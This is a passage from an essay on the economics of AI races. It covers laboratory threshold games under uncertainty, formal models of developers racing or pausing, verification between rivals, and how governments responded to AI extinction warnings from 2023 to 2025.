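Without the €15 loss, this would be a prisoner's dilemma, because a cheap chip costs its buyer 10 cents and earns the buyer only 5, although it earns the group 50. With the loss, if everyone contributes 15 chips, the group just reaches 150 and each member ends with €32.50. A member who contributes nothing while the others give 15 each saves €6 on chips but triggers the loss and ends with €22.75, so nobody gains by contributing less. Everyone contributing nothing is also an equilibrium, because one player can't supply 150 chips alone, but it leaves each player with only €16.

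Before contributing, players proposed a total for the group and pledged their own contributions, but neither was binding. Eight of the ten groups avoided the loss, and in each of the other two a single player gave far less than promised. When the size of the loss was uncertain, anywhere between €10 and €20, all ten groups avoided it.

### When nobody knows where the danger begins

Barrett and Dannenberg then introduced threshold uncertainty, so players did not know how many chips the group needed to contribute to avoid catastrophe. A spinning wheel determined the number, from 100 to 200, after they had contributed.

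Ten players can supply 100 chips cheaply, but each additional chip costs €1. Between 100 and 200 chips, each extra chip lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point, which is worth 15 cents to each player. Each player also receives the usual 5 cents per chip. The players are therefore in a prisoner's dilemma again, because the buyer spends €1 to gain 20 cents, while the group as a whole gains €2.

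The table gives the average number of chips per group.

| What players did not know | Proposed | Pledged | Contributed | Groups that avoided the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 152 | 147 | 151 | 8 of 10 |
| Size of the loss | 149 | 144 | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| Threshold | 166 | 158 | 77 | 0 of 10 |
| Both | 167 | 155 | 80 | 0 of 10 |

Sixteen of the twenty groups with an uncertain threshold contributed too little to have any chance of avoiding the catastrophe. The other four had at most a one-in-five chance, and all four lost when the wheel was spun.

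Players who didn't know the threshold pledged slightly more than those who did, but gave about half of what they pledged. Of the players who knew the threshold, 98 percent gave at least what they had pledged, whereas 82 percent of those who didn't know it gave less than they had pledged. That share was 75 percent when the size of the loss was also uncertain. Players told the researchers that they had used their proposals to encourage others to contribute. If AI developers are in a similar position, a company head who calls for restraint may sincerely want it and still hope that rivals will exercise most of it.

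Fear of the loss did raise contributions. In *Negotiating to Avoid “Gradual” versus “Dangerous” Climate Change*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) report that groups with no threshold contributed 49 chips on average, compared with 77 in groups with an uncertain one. The figures for the known and uncertain thresholds match those from 2012, so they probably come from the same groups and are not a replication.

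### How much uncertainty is too much

Barrett's theory also predicts how precisely players must know the threshold. If the threshold could be anywhere within a range of *W* chips, one more chip lowers the chance of disaster by 1/*W*, which is worth €15/*W* to the buyer. With the usual 5 cents added, an expensive chip returns more than it costs only if *W* is below about 15.8. *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) compared ranges above and below that value.

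| Threshold | What one more €1 chip is worth to its buyer | Groups that avoided the loss for certain | Players who gave at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | – | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | €1.55 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.80 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.55 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | €0.20 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The six groups that did not remove the risk in the 145 to 155 condition still had at least a 30 percent chance of escaping the catastrophe. Widening the range by five chips on each side made every group fail.

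That line depends on the size of the loss, which matters a great deal for extinction. If the players stood to lose €150 instead of €15, the critical range would be about 158 chips wide, and they would still face a coordination game even with a threshold between 100 and 200. Dannenberg and colleagues cite McBride's similar finding that greater uncertainty tends to lower contributions when success is worth little but can raise them when it is worth a lot.

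An example with invented numbers applies the same reasoning to AI. Suppose the danger point is equally likely to be at any of the next 50 steps in AI capability, and every developer has stopped before the first. A developer that takes one step alone has a 2 percent chance of causing disaster, so it is better off staying put if the disaster would be more than 50 times as bad for it as the step would be good. Extinction could easily be that bad for the people in charge. But if they thought there was only a 1 percent chance that a danger point exists, the disaster would have to be more than 5,000 times as bad to justify staying put. Uncertainty about where the danger begins therefore harms cooperation most when people also doubt that there is any danger.

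### Where cooperation held up better

Uncertainty about the threshold did less damage when groups played over several rounds. Dannenberg and colleagues had some groups play their ten-round game with a threshold equally likely to be any amount from €0 to €240. Hurlstone and colleagues calculated that these groups had about a 42 percent chance of avoiding the loss, compared with 100 percent for groups that knew the threshold was €120. Repetition may have helped, because players could see whether others were paying. But the range also started at zero, so every euro contributed lowered the chance of loss, whereas the first 100 chips in the poker-chip game did nothing to prevent the disaster.

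The results were worst when players didn't know the odds either, with particularly low and erratic contributions. In one version, a student in another room distributed 50 balls over a sheet of paper however they liked, without knowing what it was for. The distribution determined how likely each threshold was, and none of the players saw it. Games with unknown odds are the closest match to superintelligence, since nobody has a tested way to calculate how likely a given level of capability is to be dangerous.

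Brown and Kroll's *Avoiding an uncertain catastrophe* (2017) also found that uncertainty lowered contributions, but they stayed surprisingly high even when players would have done better by giving less. Contributions depended heavily on how the researchers described the uncertainty. Unequal wealth did not necessarily lower them.

These results weaken the claim that an uncertain threshold makes people give up. They don't show that people will give enough, because the 77 chips given were far more than the zero that theory predicts and still provided no protection. Using a general model, Hagel, Abou Chakra and colleagues (2016) show in *Which risk scenarios can drive the emergence of costly cooperation?* that whether groups can cooperate depends strongly on whether the danger falls steadily as people do more or falls only once they have done a lot. Partial restraint by AI developers is useful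 if each small slowdown lowers the risk a little, but if there is a sharp danger point, they could make real sacrifices and still cross it.

### Whether a warning restores cooperation

Scientists might be able to narrow the uncertainty as a threshold approaches. Hurlstone and colleagues tested this in 2025 with 240 people at an Australian university, who played in groups of six. Each player had $40. Most groups knew at first only that the threshold was between $0 and $240. Halfway through, some received a surprise warning that it was between $84 and $156, and others that it was between $108 and $132.

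The average chance of avoiding the loss was 42 percent without a warning, 38 percent with the vaguer warning and 61 percent with the more precise one. Groups that had known the threshold from the start had a 90 percent chance. The more precise warning clearly raised contributions in the second half of the game, but with only ten groups in each condition, its effect on the chance of success could have been luck. Groups given this warning contributed $124 on average. They would have been completely safe if each member had contributed $22, but only two of the ten groups contributed that much in total.

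Those warnings left the expected threshold unchanged, but a later experiment tested a warning that raised it. In *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, Hurlstone, White and Newell (2026) recruited 750 people online, put them in groups of five and gave each person 40 tokens. Some groups were told at the start that the threshold was between 50 and 150 tokens, then learned halfway through that it was higher. The table shows how many groups contributed at least 150 tokens, which was the actual or average threshold by the end of the game.

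| What players knew about the threshold | Groups that contributed at least 150 |
|---|---|
| 150 from the start | 64% |
| 100 to 200 throughout | 28% |
| 50 to 150, then 135 to 165 | 28% |
| 50 to 150, then 145 to 155 | 36% |

Neither warning reliably raised the success rate above 28 percent, the rate among groups that faced the high, uncertain threshold throughout. Warned players contributed much more in the second half than players who received no warning. But their groups had given only about 60 tokens by halfway, and the rules let a group add at most 100 more, so they needed to give nearly the maximum in every remaining round. An AI developer that pauses only after running far ahead of safety research would face a similar problem.

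The precise warning may still have helped. All the groups that received it contributed at least 100 tokens, the average threshold they had originally expected, compared with 80 percent of groups that started with the same information but received no warning.

It is hard to imagine a warning about AI being that precise. Developers can test what a system can do, but test scores do not show how capable a system would have to be for people to lose control. A warning that AI has become more dangerous, with no estimate of how much further it is safe to go, is like the vaguer warnings that failed in the experiments.

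### When one careless developer is enough

In all these games, if one player gives five chips too few, the others can make up the difference. Restraint in AI may not work that way, because a single developer that crosses the danger point could cause a disaster however careful its rivals are. Economists use the term "weakest-link good" for something that depends on the least careful or least generous party. Jack Hirshleifer (1983) gave the example of an island where each landowner maintains part of the sea wall, so the lowest part determines whether the whole island floods.

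Nobody can free ride on a sea wall like this, because an owner who neglects their stretch will be flooded too. It is therefore an equilibrium for all the owners to build high walls, but also for all of them to build low ones, since a high stretch is useless beside a low one. An owner who isn't sure the neighbours will build high may prefer to save the money.

Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990) tested such a game in the laboratory. Players chose a level of effort from 1 to 7. Each earned 60 cents, plus 20 cents for every unit of the lowest effort in the group, minus 10 cents for every unit of their own effort. Each player earned $1.30 if everyone chose 7 and 70 cents if everyone chose 1. In groups of 14 to 16, the lowest effort fell to 1 within a few rounds and stayed there. When the same two people played together repeatedly, most pairs settled on 7.

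The number of developers matters because all of them have to be careful at once. If each independently has a 95 percent chance of staying below the danger point, the chance that they all do is 90 percent with two developers, 60 percent with ten, and 36 percent with twenty. Vinge treats AI as a weakest-link problem with many developers when he remarks that somebody else will get there first. An agreement among the few companies at the frontier would be easier to reach, but it would protect people only until someone else could build a comparable system.

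Communication may also help less here than in other games. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* (2020) reports that groups did better when players could share their mood and expectations, mainly because cooperative players kept contributing after others had fallen behind, while committed free riders didn't change. A group can succeed despite a few free riders if others can cover the shortfall, but not if any one of them can cause the disaster.

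Superintelligence may not be a pure weakest-link problem, though. Careful developers could share safety methods with careless ones or build defences against their systems. Each developer that slows down might also reduce the danger, even if others continue. In either case, restraint by some developers would be worthwhile.

### From poker chips to AI companies

AI developers would have to give up more than most of these players did. The players used money they had received for the game to prevent a loss, whereas a company that holds back loses income from customers for as long as it does so. The 2026 experiment suggests that the size of the sacrifice matters. When players knew the threshold, every group reached it if they had to give up half of their tokens on average, but about a third of the groups failed if they had to give up three-quarters.

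Restraint would also require developers to give something up now for benefits that mostly come later. The Max Planck Society's *People don't put a high value on climate protection* describes a version of the game in which groups that donated enough earned a bonus of €45 per player. Jacquet and colleagues (2013), who ran it, found that no group reached the target when the bonus instead paid for planting trees, which would mainly benefit later generations. This comparison is probably too pessimistic for developers who expect superintelligence within their own lifetimes, because restraint could save their lives as well.

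The sums were small, with players in the experiment by Dannenberg and colleagues taking home about €13 on average, and a €15 loss can't show how people would act if their own lives were at stake. Most of the players were students, who had no shareholders or voters to answer to. The 2026 experiment used adults with an average age of about 40, and uncertainty about a high threshold more than halved their success rate too. That makes the general pattern more believable, but the success rates can't be applied to companies or governments.

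Some of the rules probably made cooperation easier than it would be in AI. Players in the repeated games saw exactly what everyone had paid, while developers can hide much of their work. Players also could not win a market or a war by contributing less, a motive included in formal models of AI races. Other rules made cooperation harder, because players could not sign binding agreements, inspect each other or punish cheaters. Barrett and Dannenberg think governments should rely on such measures instead of on fear alone. They point to the ozone treaty, which restricted trade with countries that stayed out, so countries could benefit from joining even if no one knew exactly where the danger began.

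## Why rivals may keep racing when both fear disaster

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed that this would be better for the world, but said it was very hard to reach an enforceable agreement. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) begin *Racing to Ruin* with this exchange and ask why coordination is so difficult.

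Unlike the laboratory games, formal models of AI races include the motive to beat a rival by taking fewer precautions. They reach different conclusions about whether fear of disaster can outweigh that motive.

### When knowing more makes a race more dangerous

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presented the first formal model of such a race, according to Roussel and colleagues. In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a random level of capability between 0 and a number µ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70 percent chance of working and a 30 percent chance of causing a disaster. When µ is high, capability matters more for winning than skipping precautions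 does.

A working AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's success is worth 1 minus the teams' "enmity". At an enmity of 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The table shows the chance of disaster in four cases, calculated with the paper's formulas.

| Teams | Enmity | µ | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
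|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

In the top row, two teams that know nothing about their capabilities both choose complete safety, because reducing it wouldn't raise their chance of winning enough to justify the danger. If they know who is ahead and by how much, a leader with a close rival reduces its safety to stay ahead. With a lead of 0.3, for example, it lowers its safety to 0.3, so that the other team could catch up only by abandoning all precautions, which would make disaster certain. The leader wins, and the chance of disaster is 70 percent.

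In this model, teams are always safest when they don't know anyone's capability, including their own. Knowing only their own capability is sometimes safer than knowing everyone's and sometimes more dangerous, as the bottom row shows. Less enmity between teams always reduces the danger, and adding teams usually increases it.

Two assumptions make the model pessimistic. The first is that a team that hates its rival enough sees the rival's victory as at least as bad as a disaster, so even the fear of extinction has a limited effect on its choices. The second is that the teams choose only once. Each can learn how far ahead its rival is but can't respond to what the rival then does.

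### How bad a disaster has to be

Roussel and colleagues instead allow disaster to be worse than defeat. In their model, two states each choose to race or pause. A state that wins safely gets 1, and a state whose rival wins safely gets 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. If anyone loses control of superintelligence, both states get −*C*, where *C* is the harm from losing control relative to the benefit of a safe win.

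In this model, a state that pauses keeps developing AI, but slowly and with maximum safety, and it can still win. If the winner raced, its system is safe with probability *s*, which Roussel and colleagues set at 0.85. The implied 15 percent risk is higher than the median estimates in the surveys of AI researchers.

A state that races while its rival pauses multiplies its odds of winning by *e* to the power of (1 − *s*)/*σ*, where a higher *σ* makes the result less predictable. With *σ* at 0.1, the multiplier is about 4.5, so even odds become 4.5 to 1, an 82 percent chance of winning. The table shows the results for two equally capable states.

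| Own choice | Rival's choice | Chance of a safe win | Chance that someone loses control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | Pause | 50% | 0% |
| Race | Pause | 69.5% | 12.26% |
| Pause | Race | 18.2% | 12.26% |
| Race | Race | 42.5% | 15% |

If the winner takes everything (*W* = 1), a state's expected payoff is its chance of a safe win minus *C* times the chance of lost control. If the rival pauses, racing would raise the chance of a safe win by 19.5 percentage points and the chance of lost control by 12.26. Pausing is therefore better if *C* is above 19.5 divided by 12.26, or about 1.59.

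If the rival races, pausing would lower the chance of a safe win by 24.3 points but the chance of lost control by only 2.74, because the rival will probably win and its system will be just as dangerous. In that case, pausing is better only if *C* is above about 8.86.

The same comparison works for any values. Let *P* be a state's chance of winning when both make the same choice, *P*ᴿ its chance when only it races, and *P*ˢ its chance when only its rival does. Pausing is at least as good as racing when:

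- the rival pauses and (1 − *s*)(1 + *C*) ≥ *W*(1 − *P*/*P*ᴿ)
- the rival races and (1 − *s*)(1 + *C*) ≥ *sW*(*P*/*P*ˢ − 1)

These agree with the thresholds in the paper, although an intermediate line of its derivation for a racing rival contains an error.

With equal states and *W* at 1, the game is a prisoner's dilemma when *C* is below 1.59. Between 1.59 and 8.86, it is a coordination game in which mutual pausing and mutual racing are both stable. Pausing is better whatever the rival does only when *C* is above 8.86. If both governments came to see lost control as four times worse, raising *C* from 2 to 8, they could still be stuck in a race.

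Greater fear would still reduce the trust that states need in order to pause, as in the earlier example with two developers. When *C* is 2, a state does better to pause if it is at least 79 percent sure that its rival will pause. That threshold falls to 31 percent when *C* is 4 and 3 percent when *C* is 8.

*C* also depends on what a government thinks of its rival. With *W* at 1, a rival's safe victory is worth zero, so *C* measures how much worse lost control would be than the rival's victory. If a president believes living under the rival would be nearly as bad as extinction, *C* is close to zero and the president should race. Two presidents can therefore agree about how likely and how terrible extinction is but disagree about whether to race.

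The thresholds vary a good deal with the assumptions.

| Assumptions, for equal states | Mutual pause is stable above | Pausing against a racer pays above |
|---|---|---|
| *W* = 1, *σ* = 0.1, 15% risk from racing | 1.59 | 8.86 |
| Smaller winner's advantage (*W* = 0.7) | 0.81 | 5.91 |
| Less predictable race (*σ* = 0.2) | 0.76 | 2.16 |
| 5% risk from racing | 2.93 | 5.16 |

In Roussel and colleagues' model, *σ* measures how much luck determines which of the two states wins. They describe it as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but in their formulas one state always wins. A model in which both might fail could give different results.

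States of unequal strength have different thresholds for pausing. Suppose the stronger state has an 88 percent chance of winning if both race or both pause. It should pause even against a racing rival once *C* is above 1.35, because it will probably win anyway. The weaker state should race even against a pausing rival until *C* reaches 3.56, because racing is its best chance of catching up. If *C* is 2.5 for both, the weaker state still races when the stronger one pauses, and the stronger state has a 62 percent chance of winning.

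People behaved similarly in the laboratory race described in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, where those who were behind chose unsafe development more often than those who were ahead. Participants also responded to their opponent's earlier choices, which suggests that carelessness and restraint can both spread between rivals. A model in which each side decides only once leaves out this effect.

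### When rivals can respond

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that can speed up or slow down at any time. Safety advances at speed *g*, and there is a risk of disaster whenever the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety. Each firm's profit grows at rate *α* when its own capability advances at full speed, and shrinks at rate *β* when its rival's does. A disaster ends both firms' profits for good.

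Suppose, for illustration, that *α* is 0.3 a year and *β* is 0.1, safety advances at half the maximum speed, and firms discount future profits at a rate of 0.3 a year. Both firms start level with safety. If both pace, their profits grow at a rate of 0.1 a year without any risk, and each firm is worth 1/(0.3 − 0.1), or 5 times its current annual profit. If both race, profits grow at a rate of 0.2, but the hazard lowers the expected value of future profits just as a higher discount rate would. With a constant hazard of *λ*, each firm is worth 1/(0.3 − 0.2 + *λ*) times its current annual profit.

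| Yearly hazard when ahead of safety | Value if both race | Value if both pace | Which can be an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 6.67 | 5 | Racing |
| 0.12 | 4.55 | 5 | Racing or pacing |
| 0.15 | 4 | 5 | Racing or pacing |
| 0.20 | 3.33 | 5 | Pacing |

The cutoffs are (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), which is 0.10 here, and (1 − *g*)*α*, which is 0.15. At exactly 0.10 or 0.15, both racing and pacing are still equilibria. When both firms slow down, each gives up some of its own growth but benefits from its rival's slower growth, so its net loss is fairly small. A leading firm that slows down while its rival keeps racing loses growth without that offsetting benefit, so slowing down is worthwhile only at a higher hazard.

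Faster safety research lowers both cutoffs because firms don't have to slow down as much. If safety research advanced at three-quarters of the maximum speed, the cutoffs would fall to 0.05 and 0.075, and it would no longer be an equilibrium for both firms to always race at a hazard of 0.12. More patient firms are also more willing to pace if the hazard grows as they get further ahead of safety research.

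The firms may not pace if they begin too late. At a hazard of 0.12, two equal firms do better to keep racing if they are more than about three months of full-speed work ahead of safety. Safety would take more than five months to catch up, and during that time the firms would remain in danger and their profits would stop growing. At a hazard of 0.15, the limit is a lead of about six months. These results assume a constant hazard, which makes waiting look worse than it would if the danger fell as safety caught up.

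These firms care only about lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also counted the harm to society.

*Racing to Ruin* examines two firms that can't restart once they stop. The danger comes only from advancing the technology, so it ends when both firms stop. Fudenberg and Koh show that if the firms see each other's decisions immediately, they never go past a certain point. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will see it and stop too. The rival would be the only one still adding to the danger, and even with a lead to gain, the extra profit from continuing wouldn't be worth the risk. The first firm therefore loses nothing by stopping first.

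The argument extends to any number of firms, so it answers Vinge's remark that somebody else will get there first. Each firm that stops can expect the others to follow, down to the last one, which also prefers to stop. But every firm has to see the danger in the same way and know that the others do too. If a single developer thinks the risk is negligible, the others can no longer expect everyone to stop. Firms may also stop dangerously late, because even a firm with no rivals would accept some risk for profit.

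### Whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma

People who want their country to race often describe the situation as a prisoner's dilemma. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) sets out their case before arguing against it. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that is at least as good as the most competent people in every cognitive field. Supporters of racing assume that developers can build AGI soon, that whoever controls it first could dominate everyone else, that a country's security depends on who controls it first, and that a rival is racing or soon will be. If all of this is true, a country that stops alone lets its rival gain the power to dominate it.

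Leopold Aschenbrenner made this case in a 2024 essay that reportedly influenced American policymakers. He wrote that "the free world's very survival will be at stake", and *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an online essay, quotes him calling hopes for a safety treaty "fanciful". The American Enterprise Institute, a research organisation that opposes a moratorium, cited the Chinese company Alibaba's plan for superintelligence, with more than $53 billion in investment.

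Supporters of racing also argue that slowing down may not improve safety much. Like Bostrom, they think safety researchers may need to study very capable systems, and they add that those systems could do some of the research. A pause would then delay safety research too. Fudenberg and Koh's model assumes that safety keeps advancing, but if these supporters are right, *g* would fall whenever the firms slowed down.

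Katzke and Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024) that the reasons for racing are also reasons not to race. If superintelligence would give one state a decisive military advantage, and states care most about survival, a state that is falling behind has a reason to attack before its rival builds it. Hurrying also makes the winner more likely to lose control of what it builds. Even if the winner keeps control, the race could undermine its own democracy. If the advantage would be much smaller, states would have less reason to fight over superintelligence but also less reason to race.

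Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, add that governments can't count AI capabilities as they count planes or missiles. Two sides might therefore go to war because each believes it is ahead. They also discuss the fear that AI could find an enemy's submarines and mobile missiles, leaving that enemy without a nuclear deterrent. The political scientist James Fearon doubts this because he thinks countermeasures could defeat even a superintelligence. If he is right, coming second in the race would be less of a disaster than supporters of racing believe.

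These arguments show that a race could be terrible for everyone. That isn't enough to refute the case for racing, because in a prisoner's dilemma mutual racing is also worse for both sides than mutual restraint. Opponents have to show that a country does better by holding back, given what its rival will do. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that racing may be justified if the rival is certain to race, but they argue that the rival isn't certain to race and that a country's own choice affects what its rival does.

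Much then depends on whether China intends to race to superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues think it does not yet appear determined to do so, while President Trump has proclaimed, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" If they are right about China, the United States could provoke the race it fears by pushing ahead. But if China is determined to race, an American pause alone would reduce the danger only a little and could leave China in the lead.

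*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* reduces the dispute to a short calculation. If neither side builds superintelligence, both get zero. If only one side builds it, that side either wins or causes a disaster. If disaster would be nine times as bad as winning would be good, building while the other side holds back is a bad bet when the chance of disaster is above 10 percent. That threshold is 1 percent if disaster would be 99 times as bad, and 50 percent if it would be only as bad as winning is good. Above the threshold, the race is a coordination game.

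In that game, the two sides can keep racing however frightened they become. The chance of disaster is the same whether one side builds or both do, so a side that holds back alone gives up its chance of winning without making anyone safer. Fear can end a race by itself only if one side's restraint makes the world noticeably safer. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a lone pause reduces the risk from 15 percent to about 12, so pausing becomes worthwhile for a side that is frightened enough. Much less fear was enough in the invented example near the beginning, where every racer added ten percentage points of risk.

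People who think disaster is unlikely will usually see the race as a prisoner's dilemma, while those who think it is likely will see a coordination game, and both can be reasoning correctly from their own estimates. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) call their report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, but they find that cooperation becomes more stable when the expected harm from AGI exceeds the advantage of being first, although countries may still race.

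### What verification would change

Verification, or checking whether a rival is really holding back, can be enough to end a race that is a coordination game. In Roussel and colleagues' model with *C* at 2, a government that sees a 50 percent chance that its rival will pause should race. If inspections raised that estimate to 80 percent, it should pause, even if nobody became more afraid of superintelligence.

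Evidence that a rival is holding back doesn't by itself solve a one-off prisoner's dilemma, because a side that knows this gains even more by racing. Verification can still help if each side has time to respond when the other breaks an agreement, because the threat of losing the rival's restraint can then keep both sides to it.

Companies can hide progress because they use AI systems internally before they release them. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* models a case in which rivals learn about a firm's progress only after a fixed delay. During that delay, a firm can race secretly and build a lead its rival can't erase. In the earlier example, two years of hidden racing would put a firm one year of full-speed work ahead. The table applies Fudenberg and Koh's formula to that example and shows the longest delay at which both firms still have enough reason to pace.

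| Yearly hazard | Longest delay at which pacing can last |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | None |
| 0.11 | 1.1 years |
| 0.12 | 2.4 years |
| 0.13 | 4.3 years |
| 0.14 | 7.5 years |
| 0.15 or more | Any length |

Transparency matters most when the danger is moderate. If the hazard is below 0.10, racing is more profitable than pacing even with full transparency. At 0.15 or more, a firm has no reason to race secretly while its rival paces. The delays in the table are long because the invented firms gain fairly little from a lead, so the delays don't show how much secrecy real companies could get away with.

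Fudenberg and Koh suggest that companies could shorten the delay by letting an outside organisation track their internal research. But mutual racing remains an equilibrium in this version however short the delay, so transparency makes restraint possible but doesn't guarantee it.

Trust also matters, because a firm may suspect that its rival would never stop. *Racing to Ruin* considers firms that would rather stop if their rival did but are unsure what kind of rival they face. If trust is low, they race until disaster happens. If it is intermediate, they may stop immediately or race forever. If trust is high, two firms willing to stop will very probably do so.

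When firms trust each other only moderately, better detection of whether a rival has stopped can make them more likely to keep racing. Suppose a firm would learn within a month that its rival had stopped. It can wait a month to see whether the rival stops, rather than risk its position by stopping first. The rival can reason the same way, so both continue. If detection becomes faster still, the first firm to stop can expect its rival to follow almost immediately, so stopping first is safe again. A modest improvement in monitoring could therefore undo an informal understanding between firms, even though a much larger improvement would protect it.

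Armstrong and colleagues found that ignorance was safest, but they studied a different kind of information from Fudenberg and Koh. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams learn how capable their rivals are, so a leader can judge how much safety it must give up to stay ahead. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms learn whether their rivals have stopped or sped up, so they can reward restraint and respond to cheating. A sensible agreement would therefore reveal as much as possible about how fast each side is going and as little as possible about how close the race is. An outside inspector could confirm that a company is keeping to an agreed pace without telling competitors what its systems can do.

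The two kinds of information are hard to separate because the evidence that a developer has slowed down may include tests of its latest systems. Rendall and colleagues point out that those tests are also imprecise. International inspectors would need access to projects that governments regard as military secrets. According to Abraham and colleagues, some researchers have proposed an international body, modelled on Cold War arms control, with real-time access to the most advanced systems and penalties for cheating. Such a body could check only the projects it knew about. Projects would be harder to hide if fewer places had enough chips and skilled people to build superintelligence.

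## How politics handled the warnings

Such inspections need governments to set them up and enforce the results. Governments had prominent warnings to act on from March 2023. For the next three years, no AI system did large-scale damage on its own, so politicians were responding to arguments and forecasts. The table shows whether each step meets the earlier test of a changed decision.

| Step | Statements | Rules | Spending on precaution | Pace |
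|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Signatories warn of losing control | None | None | No pause |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Company heads name extinction | None | None | No change |
| Bletchley summit, November 2023 | Governments accept that catastrophe is possible | None binding | First public safety institutes | No change |
| Seoul summit, May 2024 | Similar to Bletchley | Voluntary company limits | More institutes | Companies promise to stop at limits they set |
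| Paris summit, February 2025 | Catastrophe disappears | None | Little new | Leaders call for faster adoption |
| US action plan, July 2025 | Dominance comes first | Fewer | Some testing and research | Government aims to speed up |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Signatories demand a ban | None | None | No change |

### The letters of 2023 and the first summits

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from technology, asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. Its letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), called for a pause that outsiders could verify and that every key developer would join. If companies could not arrange this quickly, the institute wanted governments to impose a moratorium. OpenAI had written that "at some point" developers might need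 to agree to limit the growth of computing power used for new models, and the institute said that this point had arrived.

More than 30,000 people signed the letter calling for a pause in AI development, but the companies carried on. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, wrote a year later that they had, if anything, sped up (Aguirre (2024), in *The Pause Letter*). The letter asked all developers to stop together, but gave none of them a reason to expect that the others would. It also listed propaganda and job losses alongside loss of control, so we can't infer from a signature that the signer feared extinction.

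In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories included Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but no leaders from Meta. The statement proposes no specific measures, so a company head could sign it without changing any plans. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted it in her annual address to the European Parliament that September.

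In November 2023 Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The United States, China, 26 other countries and the European Union agreed that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberately or by accident. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, also mentions "unintended issues of control". It commits the countries to study the risks and develop their own policies, but it does not mention extinction or limit what anyone may build.

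At the summit, Britain launched an AI Safety Institute, a public body that tests advanced models and researches their dangers. Ministers told the UK Parliament it was the first in the world. It grew out of a task force with £100 million of public money. The United States announced its own institute the same week. Governments probably would not have spent money on these precautions so soon without the warnings.

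The Seoul summit of May 2024 came closest to affecting the pace of development. Sixteen companies promised to set thresholds for severe risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds. But each company chose its own thresholds, and nobody had the power to enforce the promise.

### The turn away from catastrophe

France hosted the next summit in February 2025 and called it the AI Action Summit. The final statement (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025) contains nothing about extinction, catastrophe or loss of control. In one paragraph, the signatories praise the earlier summits for their work on safety. The rest is mainly about access to AI, jobs, energy and sustainable development.

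US Vice President JD Vance told the summit that the future of AI would not "be won by hand-wringing about safety" (The Spectator, *JD Vance's full speech on AI and the EU*) and warned that "excessive regulation" could cripple the industry (Los Angeles Times, *JD Vance rails against 'excessive' AI regulation in rebuke to Europe*, 2025). Days later, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and in June the United States renamed its own the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

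Some of the change had ordinary causes. *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis by the Washington research organisation CSIS, points out that agreement was harder in Paris because more than 1,000 people from over 100 countries came, compared with 100 guests from about 30 countries at the British summit. President Macron also wanted to attract investors, and announced investment commitments of more than €109 billion. Not every government lost interest in the dangers. The United States and Britain both refused to sign the statement, but a British spokesperson complained that it did too little to address the harder questions of national security.

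A lack of information doesn't explain the change. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most prominent researchers to warn of extinction, had published the first International AI Safety Report a week before the summit, with contributions from more than a hundred people. The companies had information too. CSIS found that many had kept their Seoul promise to write safety frameworks, but that in Paris they showed off new products and none presented a framework.

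In July the White House published *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), which carries the heading "Winning the Race" and opens with President Trump's call for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". Ford (2025) explains in *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* that the plan treats AI supremacy over China as a foundation of national security and that its first pillar is faster innovation. CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2025) quotes the plan's comparison of the AI race to the space race.

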